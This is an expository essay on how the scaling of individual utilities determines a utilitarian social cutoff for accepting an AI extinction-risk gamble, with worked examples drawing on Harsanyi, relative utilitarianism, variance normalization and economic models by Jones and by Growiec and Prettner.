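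The theorem and this kind of impartiality are therefore compatible only if everyone's vNM utility is the same function of welfare, apart from an added constant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk draw this conclusion and call it incredible that everyone must have the same attitude to risk. The requirement is easier to accept on their reading, where the utilities represent how good gambles are for people, because there might be one correct attitude to risk in welfare even though people's actual attitudes differ. If the utilities represent actual preferences, as Harsanyi intended, the requirement is plainly false. The other story about the skeptic raises no such problem, because both people are then neutral to risk in welfare.

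### Whose attitude to risk the observer uses

Harsanyi had already given a different argument for the sum in 1953. It is now known as the impartial observer theorem. An impartial observer ranks social options as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. If she turns out to be the skeptic, she will have the skeptic's preferences, so she must evaluate the skeptic's prospects exactly as the skeptic would. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance. If she also satisfies the vNM axioms, she ranks options by the average of people's vNM utilities.

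The observer thus adopts each person's attitude to gambles within that person's life. But she also faces a gamble over whose life she will get, and nobody in society has an attitude to that gamble for her to adopt. Mongin and Pivato report the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that the theorem fixes an attitude to risk for the observer, although such attitudes are subjective and so another observer could rank the same options differently. The average also has the same problem with units as Harsanyi's weighted sum. Some later authors treat the observer's risk about who she will be separately from risk about outcomes. Their formula transforms each person's utility before adding the utilities together, and the transformation can differ between people.

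Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, consider the case where welfare is fully comparable. If an observer only has to respect people's rankings of risk-free outcomes, she ranks options by the sum of g(w), where w is each person's welfare and the function g may differ between observers. If she also has to respect people's rankings of gambles, g must be the same for all observers. The paper's model of the impartial observer leads to a sum of the same form. Unless g is a straight line, none of these sums is the classical utilitarian sum of welfare.

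### Dividing 100 units without any risk

Dividing goods between two people shows how much the curvature and scale of vNM utilities can matter even when nobody is gambling. Let c be the amount a person gets. Ann's vNM utility is u = c, so she is risk neutral. Bob's is u = 10√c, so he is risk averse. Ann's marginal utility is always 1, and Bob's is 5/√c. The factor of 10 is chosen so that an extra unit adds the same utility for either of them when each has 25.

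We have 100 units to divide between them. Until Bob has 25, an extra unit adds more to his utility than it would to Ann's, and after that it adds less. The sum is therefore greatest when Ann gets 75 and Bob gets 25, which gives 75 + 50 = 125. An equal division would give about 120.7. Any units beyond the first 25 go to Ann, however many there are, so with 1,000 units she would get 975.

Bob's share depends on the scale, as we can see by changing the factor in front of his square root:

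| Bob's utility | Best division of 100 (Ann, Bob) | Best division of 1,000 (Ann, Bob) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5√c | 93.75, 6.25 | 993.75, 6.25 |
| 10√c | 75, 25 | 975, 25 |
| 20√c | 0, 100 | 900, 100 |
| 100√c | 0, 100 | 0, 1,000 |

Bob would make the same choices between gambles in all four rows. The figure of 25 comes entirely from the decision to equalize marginal utilities at that amount. If we replaced his square root with the logarithm 25 ln c, which also has a marginal utility of 1 at 25, he would again get 25 units.

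His share stops growing because his utility function is curved. If his utility were also u = c, every division would have the same total utility, and maximising the sum would not favour Ann. The curvature also determines how much his share depends on the scale of his utility. Doubling that scale quadruples the amount at which his share stops growing if his utility is the square root, but only doubles it if his utility is the logarithm.

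Whether the division makes sense depends on what the curvature of Bob's utility represents. If units beyond the first 25 add less to Bob's welfare than to Ann's, a utilitarian has a good reason to give them to her. But Bob's welfare might instead rise by the same amount with every unit, just as Ann's does, and his utility might curve only because he dislikes risk in welfare. Every division of the 1,000 units would then produce the same total welfare, and Ann would get 975 of them only because of how Bob chooses between gambles, even though the division involves none.

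## How the choice of scale sets each person's weight in a catastrophe gamble

When we divided goods between Ann and Bob, the factor in front of Bob's square root determined how much he got. In the catastrophe gamble, the distance from K to G on each person's scale is a similar factor. Because there are only three outcomes, we can use simple algebra to work out exactly how this distance affects the social cutoff.

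### The social cutoff as a weighted average

Write d for a person's cutoff and r for the distance u(G) − u(K). The gamble has expected utility u(G) − δ·r. The person is indifferent between the gamble and Q when δ = d, so

u(Q) = u(G) − d·r.

Taking the gamble instead of keeping Q therefore changes the person's expected utility by

(d − δ)·r

which is a gain if δ is below their cutoff and a loss if it is above. The sum of utilities favours the gamble as long as these changes don't add up to a loss, which means that δ can be at most

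(r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

The social cutoff is thus a weighted average of the personal cutoffs, and each person's weight is their distance r. The weight is implicit, because we added the utilities without multiplying any of them by a weight. The zero of each scale cancels out, so only the units matter.

### Three ways to line up the scales

An obvious way to put two people on a common scale is to pick two outcomes and give each of them the same number for both people. With K, Q and G there are three pairs to pick from:

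| Scale | Enthusiast's K, Q, G | Skeptic's K, Q, G | Weights (enthusiast, skeptic) | Social cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K = 0, G = 1 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0, 0.98, 1 | 1, 1 | 26% |
| K = 0, Q = 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1.02 | 2, 1.02 | 33.8% |
| Q = 0, G = 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −49, 0, 1 | 2, 50 | 3.8% |

Both people have the same preferences in every row. Yet if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, taking the gamble raises total utility on the first two scales and lowers it on the third. The enthusiast gains 0.40 and the skeptic loses 0.08 on the first scale, while on the third he gains 0.80 and she loses 4.

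The skeptic's weight varies so much because her cutoff of 2% determines only a ratio. She behaves as if the fall from Q to K were 49 times as large as the rise from Q to G. The second scale sets the fall at 1 for both people, so her rise is only 1/49 and her gain from AI success adds little to the sum. If we instead set the rise at 1 for both, her fall is 49, and her loss from extinction far outweighs the enthusiast's gain from AI success.

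This gets worse with more extreme people, because on the scale with K = 0 and Q = 1, a person's weight is 1/(1 − d), which grows without limit as their cutoff d approaches 100%. If one person with a cutoff of 99.9% joins a thousand skeptics, that person has a weight of 1,000, about as much as all the skeptics together, and the social cutoff jumps from 2% to about 50%.

On the scale with Q = 0 and G = 1, each person's weight is 1/d, so the most cautious people dominate instead. If someone with a cutoff of one in a million joins a thousand enthusiasts, the social cutoff falls from 50% to about 0.1%. The social cutoff can never be higher than the smallest personal cutoff multiplied by the number of people. This scale can't represent someone who thinks Q is exactly as good as G, because no unit can make the distance between them 1.

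The scale with K = 0 and G = 1 has neither problem. Everyone has a weight of 1, the social cutoff is the plain average, and one person among 1,001 can move it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The skeptic, at least, also gains less by exaggerating. If she claimed a cutoff of 0.1%, she would lower the social cutoff from 3.8% to 0.2% on the third scale, but only from 26% to about 25% on this one. The enthusiast could still raise it from 26% to 51% by claiming that he would accept any risk at all. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about scaling rules, any rule that respects unanimous preferences can be manipulated by lying unless it makes someone a dictator.

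### The comparison with a sum of welfare

The skeptic makes the same choices in both stories about her, so with K = 0 and G = 1 the social cutoff is 26% in both.

The two stories differ in their sums of welfare. In the first story, both people have welfare 50 in Q, so the status quo totals 100. The gamble's expected total is 200(1 − δ), so it is worth taking for δ up to 50%. In the second story, the skeptic has welfare 98 in Q, which raises the status quo total to 148 and lowers the cutoff to 26%.

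| | Sum of vNM utilities (K = 0, G = 1) | Sum of welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First story: she is averse to risk in welfare | 26% | 50% |
| Second story: she sees little to gain | 26% | 26% |

The gap of 24 percentage points in the first row comes entirely from her attitude to risk. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, for example, the gamble raises expected total welfare from 100 to 120 but lowers the expected sum of vNM utilities from 1.48 to 1.20.

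In the first story, a different scale could close the gap only by ignoring the skeptic. The current scale is already right at both ends, because catastrophe is equally bad for the two people and AI success equally good. It is wrong in the middle, where the skeptic's utility for Q is 0.98 although her welfare is only halfway between catastrophe and AI success. Changing her unit changes her weight, but any weighted average of 50% and 2% is below the correct answer of 50% unless her weight is zero.

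If both people are instead neutral to risk in welfare, some scale always gives the right answer, but it might be any of the three. Suppose that Q has welfare 50 and G has welfare 100 for both of them, but that catastrophe (K) has welfare 0 for the enthusiast and −2,400 for the skeptic. Then the third scale is correct, with its cutoff of 3.8%. If K is 0 and Q is 50 for both, while G is 100 for the enthusiast and only about 51 for the skeptic, the second scale is correct. So even when attitudes to risk don't distort the scales, we need to know which differences in welfare are equally large for different people, and we can't learn this from their choices between gambles.

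### Scaling from worst to best

Several authors have tried to justify a general rule for choosing the scale. The most familiar rule sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, as our first scale does. Fleurbaey and Zuber report in *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) that people have proposed this rule many times since the 1950s and criticized it almost as often. Adding up utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism, after Dhillon and Mertens's article *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), which derived the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

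The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that society's ranking of two options should depend only on what people think of those two. Dhillon and Mertens drop the part that makes social preferences insensitive to how intensely people prefer one option to another. Their reason, given in a passage they quote at the start, is that we can tell that one person's preference is stronger than another's only by seeing how both people compare the two options with further alternatives. In our example, we can tell from the enthusiast's choices how far Q is below G only because we can compare both with K.

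Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires society to be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a person's preference by the difference between the gambles' expected utilities on that person's scale from 0 to 1.

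We can apply this to the catastrophe gamble. If δ is 26%, the gamble has utility 0.74 for both people. The enthusiast prefers it to Q by 0.24, and the skeptic prefers Q by the same amount. Society must therefore be indifferent at 26%, so this is the social cutoff. Mongin had held that equal weights require a condition that links different profiles of preferences. Karni and Weymark conclude that this claim was too strong, since information about strength of preference can justify equal weights within a single profile.

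But the information is only as good as the measure. In the first story, Q is only halfway up the skeptic's welfare scale, although her utility of 0.98 would put it almost at the top. So 0.24 doesn't measure the strength of her preference independently of gambles. Karni and Weymark adopt the measure as an ethical judgement that treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", and they call their own arguments for it contentious. If there is a fact about how well off people are, they think it implausible that the scaled vNM utilities would match it for everyone. Without that match, the rule doesn't add up welfare. They reply that a rule that did follow the facts might be unattractive, because it would give more to people with a greater capacity for well-being.

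Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, start from society's preferences instead. They ask how far society would lower one person's chance of their best outcome to raise another person's chance of theirs, with each person's chance of their worst outcome changing by the same amount in the opposite direction. A society with a cutoff of 10% gives the skeptic five times the enthusiast's weight, so it would give up five percentage points of the enthusiast's chance to add one to the skeptic's. Relative utilitarianism trades them one for one. This method is useful for inferring weights from a decision someone has already made, and it doesn't require us to say whether a percentage point does as much good for the skeptic as for the enthusiast.

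Arrow's objection to the rule was that adding another option can change the verdict on the existing ones. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, M, in which humanity survives in lasting misery. The skeptic thinks M is no worse than K. The enthusiast thinks it is far worse, as far below K as K is below G. His scale now has to stretch from M to G, so the distance from K to G shrinks to 0.5 for him and stays at 1 for her. The social cutoff becomes

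(0.5 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.02) / 1.5

or 18%, although neither the status quo nor the gamble can lead to M. If instead she is the one who dreads M, it becomes 34%. People who worry about a greater variety of terrible futures have less influence on decisions that don't involve them.

One response is to count only the available options. In a choice between keeping Q and taking the gamble, each person would then give 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. For any δ between 2% and 50%, the enthusiast and the skeptic would cancel out. In a larger group this is majority voting, and the social cutoff is the median of the personal cutoffs. Majority voting ignores how strongly people feel, and it can produce cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Schlag (2023) treats dependence on context as legitimate, and argues for making explicit which alternatives and which preferences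 over them should matter. But someone still has to choose the context, and in the example with M, including or excluding M moves the social cutoff by 8 percentage points.

Another objection is that people's best outcomes may not be equally good for them. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention an example from Luce and Raiffa about small gambles over $1. If the only possible outcomes are gaining a dollar or not gaining it, the rule counts the dollar equally for a rich person and a poor one. Defenders answer that the rule treats the two gains as equal for the sake of fairness, without assuming that they are equal. This may be a good answer for a vote, but defenders who give it must give up the idea that the total measures how much good an option does.

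### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose a different rule, which gives each person's utilities the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Most of the article is about a single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Theories then take the place of people, and each is explicitly weighted by that person's credence in it, but the mathematics is the same.

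They mainly object that scaling from worst to best ignores everything in between. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. The second theory treats almost every option as either permitted or forbidden, so a single lie spans its whole scale. When both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolute theory were 0.000001%.

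Equalizing variance gives such a theory less influence, because most of its options are far from the mean. The skeptic's preferences have a similar pattern, with K at the bottom and Q and G close together at the top. If K, Q and G are the options and each has a probability of 1/3, the standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.408 for the enthusiast and 0.467 for the skeptic. Dividing each person's utilities by their own standard deviation gives weights of 2.45 and 2.14, which raises the social cutoff slightly, from 26% to 27.6%.

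The rule is meant to give everyone an "equal say", and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer one way to make this precise that starts from the person who is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on the total. If we plot each utility function as a point, with one coordinate per option, we can measure a person's say by the distance from their point to the nearest one that represents complete indifference. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities. Another measure of distance leads back to the scale from worst to best, and a third equalizes the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

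The second argument is about voting power. If we give one theory slightly more weight, knowing nothing about how the rest will be divided, the decision will on average turn out somewhat better by that theory's standard. Equal variance is the only rule that makes this improvement equally large for every theory, measured on the same scale that we use to make the decision. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, we should instead equalize the average difference between pairs of options. For K, Q and G with equal probabilities, equalizing this difference and equalizing the average distance from the median both give 26% again.

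The variance also depends on how likely the options are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that the decision-maker would assign before having any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift with new evidence. They want the rule to cover all the decisions one might face, rather than each decision separately, which allows a decision to have higher stakes for one person than for another. They also show that rules of this kind produce circular recommendations if we rescale for each decision. The drawback of their approach, as they admit, is that a decision-maker will often have little idea where an option falls among everything that might have been possible.

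For the catastrophe gamble, the probabilities make a great difference:

| Probabilities of K, Q and G used for the variance | Skeptic's weight divided by the enthusiast's | Social cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.87 | 27.6% |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 | 26% |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.51 | 33.8% |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 25 | 3.8% |
| 1%, 49.5%, 49.5% | 2.6 | 15.2% |

When all the probability is on two outcomes, equalizing variance gives everyone the same utility difference between them, so the second, third and fourth rows are the three scales we started with. Other probabilities can produce any cutoff between 3.8% and 33.8%. These probabilities only set how much each outcome counts when we measure the spread of someone's utilities. They aren't estimates of δ, which is the same throughout. It is hard to see what evidence could settle how much human extinction should count in measuring that spread.

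The rule also doesn't try to separate welfare from attitude to risk. It calculates variance from the 0.98, whatever the reason for that number. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether such a rule describes how people's utilities really compare, corrects a true comparison for the sake of fairness, or provides a workable convention where no true comparison exists. Fairness might be a reason to use the rule even if we knew everyone's welfare, for example to stop a "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything. But if the rule is meant to describe how utilities really compare, the first story about the skeptic is a counterexample, because both people have exactly the same spread of welfare and the rule still gives them different weights and sets a social cutoff well below 50%.

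### Equal marginal utility at a poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a rule for scaling utilities of consumption without using a best or worst outcome. They choose a poverty line z and divide each person's utility by its slope there, so that an extra pound adds the same utility for everyone at the line.

Ann's and Bob's utilities, c and 10√c, were already on such a scale, with the poverty line at 25 units. Replacing the 10 with 5, 20 or 100, as we did earlier, moves the line to 6.25, 100 or 2,500 units.

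One argument for the rule starts from a requirement that Fleurbaey and Zuber place on transfers. Moving money from a person above the line to a person below it must never make things worse, as long as both stay on their own side. If Bob had a lower marginal utility at the line than Ann, a small transfer from Ann just above it to Bob just below it would reduce the total. If his were higher, a small transfer from Bob just above the line to Ann just below it would reduce the total. So their marginal utilities must be equal at the line. Given the Pareto principle and expected utility for society, this is the only scale that satisfies the requirement, provided nobody is risk loving. A risk lover's marginal utility rises with consumption, so taking money from a rich risk lover could reduce the total.

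Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that when people have different attitudes to risk, the Pareto principle is incompatible with a natural, stronger requirement. This requirement is that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one never makes things worse, provided the richer person remains at least as rich as the other. We can scale two utility curves of different shapes to have the same slope at one level of consumption, but not at every level.

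Their second argument compares levels of utility. They treat risk aversion as a burden, because a more risk-averse person would pay more to get rid of the same risk. A population that shares a risk equally should therefore count as no better off if one of its members is replaced by someone more risk averse. They also assume that adding a person at some critical level of consumption makes no difference. Together, these conditions again fix the slope of each person's utility, this time at the critical level, and set everyone's utility there to zero. If the critical level is 25, Ann's utility becomes c − 25 and Bob's becomes 10√c − 50. At 100 units she has 75 and he has 50, and at 0 she has −25 and he has −50. Bob counts as worse off than Ann with the same consumption at every level except 25.

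Scaling from worst to best has the opposite effect. If the possible amounts run from 0 to 100, Ann has a utility of 0.25 at 25 units and Bob has 0.50, and he counts as better off at every amount between the two ends. For the same reason, the skeptic appears to be almost twice as well off as the enthusiast in the status quo. In a 2017 draft of the article, Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if injuries make people more risk averse, an injury can count as a gain in utility on the scale from 0 to 1, and a health planner might want more accidents.

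With a poverty line, each person's weight also no longer depends on the best available outcome. Suppose we have 100 units to divide and set the top of the scale at 100. Bob gets 25 and Ann gets 75, just as with a poverty line of 25. If we instead set the top at 1,000, perhaps because that much was once conceivable, Bob's marginal utility is higher than Ann's until he has 250, so he gets all 100 units. With the poverty line fixed at 25, he would still get 25. More generally, Fleurbaey and Zuber show that their rule never leaves anyone below the line when there is enough to bring everyone up to it, whereas scaling from worst to best can give almost everything to one person.

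But the rule needs a line, and the choice of line determines how much Bob gets. The rule also, by design, keeps the influence of attitude to risk. The more risk averse people are, the more priority they have below the line and the less they have above it. Whether this is reasonable depends, as before, on why Bob's curve flattens.

Utility has no slope at K, Q or G until we describe them as levels of consumption, as economic models of AI risk do, so we can't yet apply the rule to the catastrophe gamble. However, Fleurbaey and Zuber note that we get their scale by setting two outcomes to 0 and 1 and then moving them closer and closer together. The nearest equivalent here would be to fix a small step close to the status quo. Q and G are only 0.02 apart for the skeptic, and she got 25 times the enthusiast's weight when we set that step to the same size for both people.

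### Why a new scale can't remove attitude to risk

A scale has only two free numbers, the zero and the unit. We can choose them to make the skeptic's utilities equal to the enthusiast's at any two outcomes, but their utilities will differ at the third because the two people have different cutoffs. Fleurbaey and Zuber state the general result that no choice of scales gives people with different attitudes to risk the same expected utility whenever they face the same risk.

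In the first story, a sum of welfare requires the skeptic's utilities for K, Q and G to be in the proportion 0, 50 and 100. Rescaling can turn 0, 0.98 and 1 into 0, 98 and 100, or into −49, 0 and 1, but Q stays 98% of the way from K to G. Moving Q to the midpoint would take a nonlinear transformation, and the numbers would then no longer describe the gambles she accepts.

Pivato proposes doing this openly. He imagines that each citizen appoints a delegate who wants the same things but is neutral to risk, and he adds up the delegates' vNM utilities instead of the citizens' own. The delegates' utilities measure the citizens' welfare, so their sum is the one classical utilitarians had in mind. The skeptic's delegate would accept a risk of up to 50% in the first story but only 2% in the second, which is the skeptic's own limit. She makes the same choices in both stories, so we can't use them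 to decide which delegate she should appoint.

We would need evidence about the size of welfare differences that doesn't come from gambles. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) revives the economist Francis Edgeworth's nineteenth-century suggestion to count the smallest differences that a person can notice. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents can buy, while someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth. The number of noticeable steps between two outcomes measures the welfare difference between them, and treating a step as equally large for everyone gives a common unit. Unlike the three rules above, this method can change the shape of a person's utility curve as well as its scale. But people dispute whether a barely noticeable improvement is worth the same to everyone. Applying the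 method to the catastrophe gamble would also require counting the noticeable steps between the status quo and extinction, even though nobody would be alive to notice extinction.

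## Risk aversion in economic models of AI growth and extinction

Economists who model AI risk usually describe the status quo (Q) and AI success (G) as levels of consumption. A person's utilities for Q and G then come from a curve relating utility to consumption, and we can use its slope to put people on a common scale. In the best-known model of this kind, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth from its usual 2% a year to 10% (*The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023).

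### From the value of a year of life to a cutoff

Jones gives a person who consumes c in a year the utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where γ is the curvature and ū is a constant. If γ = 0, the curve is a straight line. If γ = 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, which rises without limit, though ever more slowly. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however much a person consumes.

Death has utility 0. As with any vNM utility, this choice of zero is arbitrary, but once we make it, ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets ū by using the value that Americans place on their lives. A common estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In the model, this value is

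v(c) = u(c) / (u'(c) · c).

Dividing utility by u' converts it into money, and dividing that by c converts it into years of consumption. If we measure consumption in multiples of today's US average, v(1) has to be 6, so ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

In Jones's first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worth it as long as 1% of v is less than 10% of a year's consumption, so society should stop when v reaches 10. With log utility, v rises so slowly that this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk is 33%. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is just 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v starts at 6, society should never run AI in that case, even with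 log utility.

His second model is closer to the catastrophe gamble, because the whole risk comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows by 10% a year. A planner adds up everyone's utility over all future years, discounted at an effective rate of 2% a year. Call the totals U₀ without AI and U₁ with AI that goes well. Since extinction has utility 0, the gamble is worth (1 − δ)U₁, and the cutoff is

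δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

With γ = 2, the totals are 325 and about 342 per person, so even permanent 10% growth adds only 5% to the value of the future. With log utility, they are 350 and 550. Jones reports these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

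The results in the middle column depend heavily on whether utility has an upper bound. With γ = 2, infinite consumption is barely better than 10% growth, since both bring people close to the bound. With γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

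In the last column, AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner can compare the extra years of life with the years lost to extinction without converting consumption into utility. Curvature therefore matters much less, and even the planner with γ = 3 would accept a risk of more than one in four.

The 4.9% figure comes from the working paper and may not appear in the published article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview-based piece from May 2024, gives the cutoff without mortality gains as 4%. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of slides that summarises the published article, gives 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3. The second model had changed in the meantime. A forum post named after the paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*,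 describes a version in which the planner can discount future generations at a different rate than people apply to their own futures. In all versions, the cutoff is about a third with log utility and a few percent at most with γ of 2 or 3.

### People who differ in wealth or curvature

Jones points out that people with different levels of consumption or values of γ will feel very differently about AI. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should be more willing to gamble, while people who are rich or very risk averse should be less willing. In the SIEPR piece he adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does. But his model has a single planner with a single γ, so we can't use it to decide what to do when people disagree.

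We can use Jones's utility function to work out how wealth affects the cutoff. Suppose that everyone has γ = 2 and that AI success would immediately and permanently multiply each person's consumption by 55, while without AI it would stay the same. Someone with the average US consumption has a utility of 6 now and 6.98 after success, which gives a cutoff of 14%. (This is higher than Jones's 4.9% because here there is no growth without AI.) The cutoff is 28% for someone with half the average consumption and 7% for someone with twice the average. These cutoffs differ only because the three people start at different points on the same utility function.

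The function gives implausible results for much poorer people, though. With γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which is zero when consumption is a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, life is worse than death in the model. Jones mentions that US living standards are around 50 times those in the least developed countries, so he can't apply this function to people there without changing ū. He is probably right that they would accept more risk for the sake of growth, but this function wrongly implies that they would accept any risk, however large.

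### What happens when we add them up

Now suppose that everyone has the average consumption but people differ in γ. We can add their utilities with Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule, putting the poverty line at current consumption so that an extra dollar today is worth the same to everyone. If the slope at c = 1 is 1 for every person, Jones's function becomes

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ).

Jones doesn't combine people with different values of γ, so the calculations below extend his model. Success again multiplies consumption by 55, the increase that was optimal with log utility in his first model.

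| γ | Utility of K, Q, G | Personal cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 6, 60 | 90% |
| 1 | 0, 6, 10.0 | 40% |
| 2 | 0, 6, 6.98 | 14% |
| 3 | 0, 6, 6.50 | 7.7% |

Everyone assigns utility 0 to K and 6 to Q, which is the scale with K = 0 and Q = 1 multiplied by six. This follows from assuming that everybody values a year of life at six years of consumption, because v(1) equals u(1) when marginal utility and consumption are both 1. If people disagreed about the value of life, equal marginal utility today would no longer make extinction equally bad for them.

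In a group of ten people, one has γ = 0 and nine have γ = 2. Their total utility under the status quo is 60. Success gives the person with γ = 0 a utility of 60 and each of the others 6.98, for a total of about 122.8. The social cutoff is therefore 1 − 60/122.8, or 51%, although nine of the ten would refuse any risk above 14% and the simple average of their cutoffs is 22%. At a 50% risk of extinction, the nine each lose about 2.5 units of expected utility, or 22.6 in total, but the person with γ = 0 gains 24.

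This happens because the social cutoff weights each person's cutoff by their distance from K to G, which is 60 for the person with γ = 0 and about 7 for each of the others. A larger prize widens the gap between these weights. If success multiplies consumption by a thousand, a person with γ = 0 has a utility of 1,005 in G, while the utility of someone with γ = 2 rises only from 6.98 to 7.00. One person with γ = 0 in a group of a hundred then raises the social cutoff from 14% to 65%, while the unweighted average of the hundred cutoffs is 15%.

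Hardly anyone has γ = 0 over such a range, since it would mean valuing the thousandth income as much as the second. The effect is much smaller with log utility (γ = 1). If the one unusual person among the ten has log utility, the social cutoff for a 55-fold gain is 18%, against a plain average of 17%. With a thousandfold gain and one such person in a hundred, the cutoff is 15%. But if consumption becomes infinite, anyone with γ of 1 or less has infinite utility in G. One such person then outweighs any finite number of cautious people, and the sum favours the gamble at any risk below 100%. Jones can avoid this result by giving his planner a γ above 1, but a rule that adds up actual preferences must use the γ each person has.

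The level of consumption at which we equalize marginal utility also matters. These are the social cutoffs for the same ten people and a 55-fold gain:

| Scale | Social cutoff |
| --- | --- |
| Equal marginal utility at half of today's consumption | 74% |
| Equal marginal utility at today's consumption (K = 0, Q = 6) | 51% |
| Equal marginal utility at twice today's consumption | 29% |
| Equal marginal utility at 55 times today's consumption | 14% |
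| K = 0, G = 1 | 22% |
| Q = 0, G = 1 | 15% |

Moving the poverty line from today's average consumption to half or twice that amount changes the social cutoff by more than 20 percentage points, although today's average seems a sensible choice.

The value of life also has a large effect on the social cutoff. If the nine people with γ = 2 valued a year of life at twelve years of consumption instead of six, while the person with γ = 0 still valued it at six, the cutoff with equal marginal utility today would fall from 51% to 36%. Each of the nine would have a utility of 12 in Q and so would lose twice as much from extinction.

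### How *The Economics of p(doom)* treats curvature

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also have a benevolent planner weigh faster growth against extinction, but they find far lower cutoffs. In one of their scenarios, AI takes over all important decisions. If the AI shares human goals, consumption grows by as much as 30% a year, and if it doesn't, everyone dies immediately. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. They call the curvature θ and try values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. With a discount rate of 3% and θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. With θ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk below 100%, because AI success has infinite total utility.

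They also calculate how long extinction would have to be delayed for the planner to accept AI that was certain to cause it. With the same growth and discount rates, the required delay is 42 years if θ = 1, 196 years if θ = 1.5, and 379 years if θ = 2.

It would be easy to conclude from these figures that a realistic curvature makes almost any extinction risk unacceptable. However, raising θ does two things in this model. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

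u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. Utility is zero at C = 1, and death also has utility zero. Jones adjusts ū whenever he changes γ, so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant, so the value of life changes with θ.

We can tell by how much. Their results for θ = 1 imply that C is about 47,000 today, and the same number reproduces their results for θ = 1.5 and θ = 2. From this we can calculate the value of a year of life in their model, and also what the cutoffs would be if we kept their growth and discount rates but fixed that value at six years of consumption, as Jones does:

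| θ | Their cutoff | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if that value is 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Nobody values a year of life at 432 years of consumption, let alone 47,000. At θ = 1.5, most of the planner's extreme caution comes from the high value placed on life, not from the curvature itself. When the value of life is held fixed, the cutoff still falls from 59% to 7.8% as θ rises, so Growiec and Prettner are right that the results are very sensitive to curvature. But their baseline of 0.28% isn't a good estimate of the risk someone with θ = 1.5 would accept.

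Growiec and Prettner are cautious about treating their planner as a stand-in for humanity. One concern is that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and these people seem unusually willing to accept existential risk. Humanity would then act as if it were much less risk averse than its average member. Growiec and Prettner suggest that their results for θ of 1 or less partly represent this situation. In the group of ten, we got a similar result without giving anyone special power. The person with γ = 0 dominated because we added up utilities on a scale that made extinction equally bad for everyone.

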